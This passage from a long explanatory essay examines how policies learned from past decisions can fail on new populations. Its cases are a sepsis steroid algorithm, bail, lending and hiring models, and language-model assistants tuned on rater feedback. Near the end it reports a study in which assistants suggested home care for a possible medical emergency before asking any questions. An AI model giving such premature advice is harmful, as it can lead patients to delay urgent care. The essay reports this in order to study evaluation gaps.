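and it can never exceed 1 under any policy. For the other hospitals, where 32.3% died, the average was about 0.35.

The researchers also tried a reward that adds small amounts for daily improvement, but these additions are too small to explain the difference. A survivor whose organ-failure score fell from the Boston median of 6 to zero would gain only about 0.15 more, so the estimates are not on the stated scale. Because the method is this far off for the one policy whose value is known, there is little reason to trust its estimate that another policy is better by 0.1.

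Zhang and colleagues also show that patients with higher estimated values survived more often. The estimates therefore distinguish healthier patients from sicker ones, but this doesn't show that following the policy would make anyone healthier.

#### Who is missing from the records

The study excluded every patient who had no record of receiving steroids. A doctor deciding on the first day cannot know whether a patient will receive them later, and so cannot tell whether the patient belongs to the policy's target population. The learned policy differs from the doctors mostly in giving steroids less often. On the first day at the eICU hospitals, it would have treated 22% of patients, while doctors treated 47%. But the exclusion removed the patients who could show what happens without any steroids.

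Few of the remaining patients received the full series of doses that the policy recommends. If doctors agreed with a policy on 60% of days, independently from one day to the next, they would follow it for a whole week in 0.6⁷ ≈ 2.8% of patients, or about 10 of the 372 patients in the second database. Joining days from different patients uses more records, but it assumes that the 17 covariates capture everything that affects what happens next. If two patients look alike in the data but one is getting worse for an unrecorded reason, joining their days gives the wrong answer.

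#### When a second hospital repeats the mistake

Scoring a policy at another hospital guards against confounding only if the two hospitals' confounding differs. In a hypothetical case, steroids have no effect. Half of the patients with a given set of covariates are frail, but nobody records this. Of the frail patients, 60% die, compared with 20% of the rest, so 40% die overall, regardless of which patients doctors give steroids.

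Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are frail, and 60% of frail patients and 20% of the others die whether or not they receive steroids. Doctors at the first hospital give steroids to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, so the death rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52% among treated patients and 28% among untreated patients. An algorithm that learns from these records will recommend withholding steroids and predict that the overall death rate will fall from 40% to 28%. If doctors at the second hospital have the same habits, the death rate among untreated patients in its records will also be 28%, so the prediction will seem correct even though withholding steroids from everyone would leave the overall rate at 40%.

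At a third hospital, doctors worry that steroids will worsen infections in frail patients, so they treat only 20% of them and 80% of the others. The figures are now reversed, and the policy appears to raise deaths from 40% to 52%. The patients and the drug's effect are the same at all three hospitals, so the difference in results comes from the doctors' habits rather than the population. Testing a policy at a second hospital can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

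The policy's preference for fewer steroids could result from this kind of confounding if doctors tend to reserve steroids for the sickest patients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove the bias that doctors' choices introduce, and they call for trials before anyone uses the policy.

The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. Zhang and colleagues note that the study evaluated the rule on data from multiple hospitals. Results that agree across many hospitals are less likely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect a habit that most doctors share, such as adding a drug when a patient is deteriorating in ways the records do not capture.

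To test such a rule efficiently, researchers could record its choice and the doctor's for each patient and randomize only when the two differ. The other patients would get the same treatment either way, so they do not affect the comparison. Running the same trial at several hospitals would also show whether the rule's advantage depends on the population.

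## Bail, lending and hiring, where past decisions hide outcomes

Courts, banks and employers learn outcomes only for the people they release, lend to or hire, but a policy trained on those outcomes has to work for every defendant or applicant. This is called the selective labels problem.

The missing outcomes affect only part of the comparison between a new policy and the old decisions. Let D be 1 if the earlier decision-maker accepted a person and 0 if not, and let Y be the gain from accepting that person instead of turning them away. Then

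V(π) − V(old) = E[π(X)(1 − D)Y] − E[(1 − π(X))DY]

The average containing (1 − π(X))D covers people whom the old decision-maker accepted and the new policy would reject, and their outcomes are on record. The average containing π(X)(1 − D) covers people whom the old decision-maker rejected and the new policy would accept, and their outcomes are unknown. If the new policy only adds rejections, an analyst can estimate its value without guessing any missing outcomes.

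### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this asymmetry in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, for whom a judge had to decide on pretrial release. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so "crime" in the paper's main New York estimates means failing to appear.

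The researchers trained a model on the released defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. Its AUROC among other released defendants was 0.71. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56.3% of these released defendants failed to appear.

These releases might be mistakes, or judges might accept a high risk because they think jail is so harmful. To tell the two apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse in the same period see similar defendants.

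Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. Outcomes are recorded for everyone released, so the analyst can start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the 10 riskiest for detention. If 6 of those 10 failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, 3 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate.

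In New York, the stricter judges detained a share of defendants 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. If they had chosen the additional detainees by predicted risk, the same increase in detention would have cut failures by 32.9%, or they could have matched the 18.7% reduction by detaining only 6.3 points more. The stricter judges were jailing low-risk people while releasing high-risk ones, which a high tolerance for risk cannot explain.

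Chen and colleagues call this method heuristic. It assumes that the most lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting risky defendants from unrecorded facts. If they were, some of the credit given to the model would belong to them. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. If those judges had a special skill, the model would have predicted too few failures among defendants released by stricter judges, but its predictions were about right.

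#### Replacing every decision

Using the model for all decisions would also mean releasing people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would fail to appear in court at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the policy would cut failures to appear by 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 42% without increasing failures to appear.

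If judges detained people for good reasons that the records omit, these estimates overstate the policy's benefits. The researchers therefore tested an extreme assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The estimated reduction in failures to appear then fell to 58.3% of the original, or about 14%, and the reduction in jailing fell to 44.2% of the original, or about 19%. Hidden outcomes could account for up to 10 percentage points of the original 24.7% reduction in failures to appear. Some of the gain remains because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are known.

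The researchers found the same pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties. They estimated that the policy would cut failures to appear and rearrests, taken together, by 18.8% at the same release rate.

### What survives weaker assumptions

Later research on the New York courts reached more limited conclusions that depend less on guesses about detained defendants. A 2024 study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan again used the near-random assignment of cases to test whether judges' decisions reflect accurate beliefs about risk, as The Jerusalem Post describes. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure does not measure how much better an algorithm would do, and Rambachan cautions that whether replacing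 judges would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated the average of the hidden outcomes. If defendants were randomly assigned to a judge who released everyone, that judge's records would show the true rate of misconduct, which here includes both missed court dates and new arrests. No such judge exists, so they estimated the rate from the pattern across real judges.

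Suppose judges who release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 25%, 28%, 31% and 34% of those they release. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 37%. For a judge who releases 80%, the implied rate among the detained defendants is

(37 − 0.8 × 31) / 0.2 = 61%

The method does not require judges to agree on who is risky, but its estimate depends on the shape assumed for the line beyond the most lenient judges.

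Arnold and colleagues applied it to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would engage in misconduct if released, a gap of 9.0 points. Among the defendants judges released, the gap was 6.6 points.

They then tested an algorithm similar to that of Kleinberg and colleagues, setting its cutoff so that it released as many people as the judges did. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, even though it did not use race as an input. Two other ways of extending the line gave gaps of 8.0 and 8.6 points.

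An analyst who looked only at released defendants would have estimated this racial disparity at about 6.7 points. Hidden outcomes therefore made the algorithm look fairer than it was, but only by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The error in predicted risk may have been larger.

Correcting for hidden outcomes can also improve predictions. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the near-random assignment of judges to build new algorithms for the New York courts. The new algorithms removed the disparity between defendants with the same potential for misconduct and predicted misconduct more accurately. The missing outcomes had therefore made the original algorithm less accurate while making it look slightly fairer.

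### Reject inference in lending

Lenders often cannot compare lenient and strict officers, because they make most decisions with a single scoring rule. Many instead use reject inference, which estimates outcomes for rejected applicants so that a model can learn from everyone who applied.

An invented example shows why this may be necessary. A bank has 1,000 applicants, half with a long credit history and half with a short one. It approves all 500 with a long history, and 95% of them repay. Loan officers interview the 500 with a short history and approve the 100 who make the best impression, and 90% of those repay. Only 60% of the other 400 would have repaid if approved. As before, a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so the bank breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%.

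A model trained on the 600 borrowers predicts repayment rates of 95% and 90%, both above break-even, so it approves everyone. Of those borrowers, 35 defaulted, which suggests a default rate of 5.8%. When the bank uses the model on all 1,000 applicants, 195 default, a rate of 19.5%. Its profit falls from 85 under the officers to 5 under the model.

On some measures, however, a model scores worse on accepted borrowers than it would on all applicants. In this example, the AUROC is 0.56 among the 600 borrowers but would be 0.73 among all applicants. The officers had already rejected most of the bad risks in the short-history group, so the two groups differ less in risk among borrowers than among applicants. The bank would underestimate how well the model ranks applicants and overestimate the quality of the loans it approves.

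Different ways of filling in the missing outcomes lead to different decisions about applicants with a short history, whose true repayment rate is 66%.

| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Estimated repayment rate for the whole group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All would default | 18% | Reject all |
| They would repay as often as approved applicants with the same records | 90% | Approve all |
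| They would default twice as often as those approved applicants | 82% | Approve all |

The first assumption leads to the better decision here, although its estimate is far too low. If the rejected applicants were good risks, the same assumption would exclude a profitable group. Chen and colleagues describe a more selective approach, in which analysts assume a bad outcome only for people whom several decision-makers consistently reject. This helps if the decision-makers are right, but it adds any prejudice they share to the training data.

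Kleinberg and colleagues used the second assumption for detained defendants. It adds no information about repayment, because it gives rejected applicants the outcomes the model would have predicted for them.

#### Lending to some applicants who would have been refused

A lender can replace these assumptions with evidence by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If the invented bank lends to 50 of the 400, it should expect about 30 to repay and to lose about 10, compared with a loss of 80 for every 1,000 applicants if it adopted the model. The estimated repayment rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Lending to all 400 would break even only if 77.5% repaid, so a result near 60% would be strong evidence against approving everyone.

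The sample must be random. If officers choose the 50 most promising rejected applicants, their repayment rate will overstate how often the rest would repay. When the lender evaluates the model, it also needs to keep these loans separate and give them more weight, since each of the 50 represents eight applicants.

Recent research on selective labels in lending mostly lacks repayment data for people whom a real lender refused. Chen and colleagues used real home-loan repayment records but simulated the officers' rejections, and Valdrighi and colleagues simulated the lending process. Neither study therefore measures how large the error is for people who were actually refused.

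The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, but Liu, Molinari and Velez warn that figures based only on observed outcomes can misrepresent a system's performance. The invented bank could report its 5.8% default rate accurately and still mislead a regulator about what the model would do.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Employers risk less than lenders when they explore, because an interview is a much smaller commitment than a loan. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two ways of choosing whom to interview, using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

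Li and colleagues trained both models on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used the models to select applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. They avoided the common shortcut of counting applicants without an interview as failures, which is like treating every rejected borrower as a defaulter.

The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

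score(x) = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × b(x)

b(x) is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, but b(x) is 0.01 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Their scores are about 12% and 20%, so the exploring model ranks the second applicant higher. If people like the second applicant do badly in interviews, the prediction for them falls. The bonus shrinks however they do, because the model has more data on them.

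The table compares the models with the company's recruiters. The last row covers only people the company interviewed, and its figures are calculated from the hire rates published by Li and colleagues. In that row, a model trained to imitate the recruiters' choices stands in for the recruiters.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
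| Share of women among those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hire rate among those selected (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Hire rate among the top-ranked quarter of actual interviewees | 10% | 18% | 20% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard model, which learned only from past interviewees, selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring model selected far more. The two models' hire rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so for the company the standard model performed about as well as the exploring one during these 16 months. Its narrower choices mainly harmed the Black and Hispanic applicants it passed over.

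A quota alone does not explain the exploring model's results. When Li and colleagues required the standard model to match the makeup of the applicant pool, its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. They suggest that the quota forced the model to choose minority applicants at a steady pace, even when those applying at the time were weaker. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs slightly lowered its hire rate and reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share.

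#### How far to trust the hire rates

The estimates of 32% and 27% depend on outcomes nobody observed, because recruiters had rejected many of the applicants the models chose. To estimate those outcomes, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewees who resembled the models' choices. If recruiters had rejected weak applicants for reasons missing from the data, this weighting would make both models look too good.

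Recruiters at this company had little information that the models lacked. They never met the applicants and saw mostly standardized forms, though they could see, for example, which university someone had attended, while the models had only its rank and region. Li and colleagues also compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company assigned applicants at random. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose were no more likely to get the job than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters made little use of unrecorded information and that the error from hidden outcomes was small.

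Li and colleagues also tested both models on applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. The researchers take these differences as further support for both models, but each is only about as large as its standard error.

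The number of job openings also limits the possible gain. The company hired roughly 200 people from 2,275 interviews in the test period. At a hire rate of 32%, the same interviews would produce more than 700 hires. If the number of openings stayed the same, the company would have to turn down many people whom it would have hired against weaker competition. A better model might then let the company interview fewer people or hire better employees, but it could not triple the number of hires.

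Hiring is also the company's own judgment, so a model that predicts it well may reproduce the interviewers' biases. Performance ratings were available for only 180 of the workers the company hired. Scores from the two models were weakly positively correlated with top ratings, though this could be due to chance, while scores from the model that imitates recruiters were negatively correlated with them.

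Finally, the real data do not show that the model learned from exploring. Li and colleagues could update it only with outcomes for people whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it could be updated with only those 5 outcomes. Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning by either model in the test period and used simulations to study it. The experiment supports interviewing a wider range of people, but a company would have to let the exploring model choose real interviewees to find out how much it learns.

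### Comparing a policy with the people it replaces

A policy that makes errors because some outcomes were hidden may still be better than the decisions it replaces. Ludwig and Mullainathan, economists who co-wrote the 2017 bail study, describe the existing justice system as inconsistent and often mistaken, and say that judges treat the same type of defendant very differently.

Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence that this inconsistency does harm. They trained another model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This method did better than the judges. The model used only recorded facts, so whatever else influenced the judges, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average. There is similar evidence in the hiring data, where the interviewees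 whom a typical recruiter would have ranked highest were no more likely than others to get the job.

A court could reduce missed court dates by adopting a bail algorithm but increase racial disparity, unless it used a corrected version like the one from 2025. In the New York data that Arnold and colleagues used, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points. The algorithm's gap was 10.4 points at the same overall release rate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the judges' gap, or about 5 points, to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corresponding figure for the algorithm is 7.9 points.

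Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in the racial makeup of the jail population. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those judges detained and 90.1% of those the study's main algorithm would detain. But this measure combines the two groups, and the Black share rose by a few points while the Hispanic share fell. The measure also does not compare people with the same potential for misconduct.

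The estimated gains also assume that judges always follow the algorithm, but judges can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to measure whether such overrides add useful private information or bring back human error. This can help courts choose between an algorithm that decides and one that advises. Courts would make worse decisions if they removed discretion from a judge whose overrides improve on the algorithm. Where overrides make decisions worse, the gains in practice will be smaller than the simulations suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that only experimental pilots can show the actual effect on decisions.

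## Language-model assistants trained on raters and used by the public

A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT is also a policy. Given a request x, it produces an answer y with probability π(y | x), and the outcome is how well that answer serves the person who asked. Its value is

V(π) = Σ p(x) Σ p(u | x) Σ π(y | x) · r(u, x, y)

where p(x) is the share of requests of kind x, p(u | x) is the share of those requests that come from people of type u, and r(u, x, y) is how good the answer is for such a person.

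Developers first train the model to predict text and then tune it on human feedback. Raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. From these choices, developers usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). In the common Bradley–Terry version, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes, the scores satisfy

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

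The developers then adjust the assistant to give answers with higher scores. Direct preference optimization adjusts the assistant from the raters' choices without using a reward model.

The reward model's score r(x, y) does not depend on who is rating. If 70% of choices favor y₁ over y₂, y₁ scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, whether every rater picks it 70% of the time or 70% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict most choices correctly and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

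An assistant faces covariate shift when the public asks different questions from those in the training data, and conditional shift when people send the same request but want or need a different answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the secular answer by 1 point and the rest prefer the religious one by 1 point. The secular answer is then better by 0.4 points on average among raters, but worse by 0.4 among users with the opposite split. If users mention their faith in the request, the assistant can give each person the right answer whatever the split.

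Tuning can cause failures even when raters and users are the same people. The reward model learns from raters' judgments of one set of answers, but the tuned assistant produces different answers, which the reward model may score wrongly. A bad answer is therefore not enough evidence that the raters differed from the users.

### Whether it matters who the raters are

Most feedback datasets record little about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exception. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Groups raised somewhat different topics. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. People also disagreed about answers to nearly identical requests, such as whether God exists, which both religious and nonreligious participants asked.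 If a model's raters and users come from different groups, they may therefore differ both in what they ask and in which answers they prefer.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test training mismatch directly. They let a sample of participants choose one of the 21 models by average rating, then measured how well the choice suited other people. Samples of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the US population as a whole than 100 representative participants did. Samples of 100 White participants chose models that suited the whole population better than the representative samples' choices did, but suited non-White participants worse. Smaller samples also chose worse models, which is estimation loss. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside up to three others.

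Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to tune new models. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on

- all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters
- the same comparisons, reweighted toward the demographics of US adults
- 5,737 comparisons from 145 raters, whom a lottery selected to match those demographics.

GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, and the panel's model beat it in 61.8%.

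Demographics probably explain only a small part of the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting has the same objective as training on the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. The rest of the advantage may come from which 145 people the lottery drew, or from making about 20 training passes over a small dataset instead of two over the full one. The panel model still ranked highest when the researchers shortened its training. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in PRISM's US sample. The 52.0% is a better guide to the effect of demographics, but it also reflects a change that gave talkative raters less influence.

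In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters while keeping the requests and answers fixed. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and tuned separate models on different groups' ratings. An AI judge rated models tuned on women's ratings 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and White and Black raters' models differed by 4.6 points on the same measure.

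This shows that raters affect what an assistant does, but not that a mismatch harms users. The judge applied one standard to every model, so we don't know whether men, for example, would have preferred the model tuned on men's ratings. Raters in the same group also often disagreed, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. How the researchers combined ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. Averaging all the ratings of an answer reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, compared with 15.8 points for a majority vote.

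Elle tested whether seven existing reward models matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than others, using 493 opinion-survey questions. For each question, Elle converted the models' scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education.

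The measure may partly reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, which Elle's method converts to 50% each, its alignment is 0.9 with a group split 60–40 but only 0.6 with a group split 90–10. This could help explain why groups with more extreme political views ranked low. Elle also did not vary the raters who trained the models, so the study cannot show that the raters caused the pattern.

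*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models do worse on preference datasets other than the ones they were trained on. This drop may not be due only to different raters, because the datasets also differ in their requests, answers and rating rules, and one uses ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

### What broad training data can fix

Assistants learn from text by a very wide variety of people before raters see any of their answers. They are therefore less likely than a model trained at one hospital to meet a kind of person or request absent from the training data. This is a good reason to expect covariate shift to do less harm, especially for factual questions to which everyone needs the same answer, but it is a weaker reason when people want different things.

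Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English almost always expressed secular values and emphasized self-expression. The models' range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. This figure excludes cases where people chose an ordinary Llama answer over the specially selected ones, so it does not mean that 59% of users would be dissatisfied.

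The models had learned about other values but rarely expressed them by default. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model for four answers with diverse values.

The default answers also limit what developers can learn from raters. If all the candidate answers are secular, even a perfectly representative group of raters cannot reveal a preference for a religious one. The lack of overlap here is in the actions rather than the people. Zhang and colleagues found that standard tuning methods were poor at learning these preferences from PRISM's answers, despite its varied raters, and did much better with deliberately varied answers.

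Telling a model which group the user belongs to does not reliably fix the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked models to rate texts as members of particular groups would. The instruction tended to move all of a model's ratings in the same direction, whether or not that brought them closer to the group's own. It often helped with politeness, which the models had initially rated too low, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.58 for people. For offensiveness, it often moved ratings further from people's. Elle also found no evidence that prompts could remove the reward models' biases. An assistant can instead ask what the user wants, so that the answer adds the unrecorded difference to the request.

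### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often test assistants with another language model playing the user. If simulated users behave differently from people, the test measures the assistant's performance incorrectly, even if the assistant's raters perfectly represent the public. The studies below examine this testing mismatch, but none of them varies whose data the assistant was trained on, so they cannot show that a training mismatch caused a failure.

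*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The assistant, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Simulated users were more polite and provided more information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short when simulating users, compared with 29.0% of people's messages.

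Part of the gap may come from participants making mistakes while playing a role. The test counts a task as successful only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, so a participant who forgets part of the written instructions can cause a failure. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures successful, and 33% of those scored as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, participants disagreed with the automatic score on nearly half of the conversations. An institution that wants to know whether customers got what they needed should therefore also ask them.

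Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They chose 18 retail tasks on which the assistant, GPT-4o, had averaged 50% success with a simulated user, with three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. With US participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. Its success rate was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, about 11 points lower than the simulation predicted.

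The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 Black participants were in that age group. The assistant may have learned from too little text in this dialect, but the researchers did not examine its training data. They also could not separate the effects of dialect and race, because the groups differed in both.

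Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, within the range for young adults in the two US groups. No difference between countries was statistically significant. This fits the argument that broad training data help with ordinary tasks. However, all the participants were proficient in English, and groups of about 40 people may have been too small to detect moderate differences.

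Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulations understate success on the hardest tasks. On tasks that the assistant never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers measured difficulty with only five attempts per task, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the difference on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, where the rate with people was only 39.0%.

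### Medical advice

The gap between test results and real use was much larger in a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what care to seek. The language models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone on the scenarios. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they chose.

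The models' medical knowledge therefore poorly predicted how much people would benefit from access to them. Simulated patients did not predict the failures either. Testing also differed from use, because the models tested alone received the complete scenario, while in conversation they received only what a person thought to mention, and that person then had to interpret the answer. The study did not compare the participants with the people whose ratings had trained the models. Its models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for current assistants.

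Newer models can still give advice before they have the necessary facts. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with vague messages. One patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but later messages revealed diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and abnormal breathing, which can indicate a life-threatening emergency. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models suggested home care before the patient had answered any questions.

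Adding an instruction to first ask about urgent risks reduced this to 0 of 12, but the models still did not always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves or had a language model play the patient, so it is still unknown whether real patients would answer the questions or seek care sooner.
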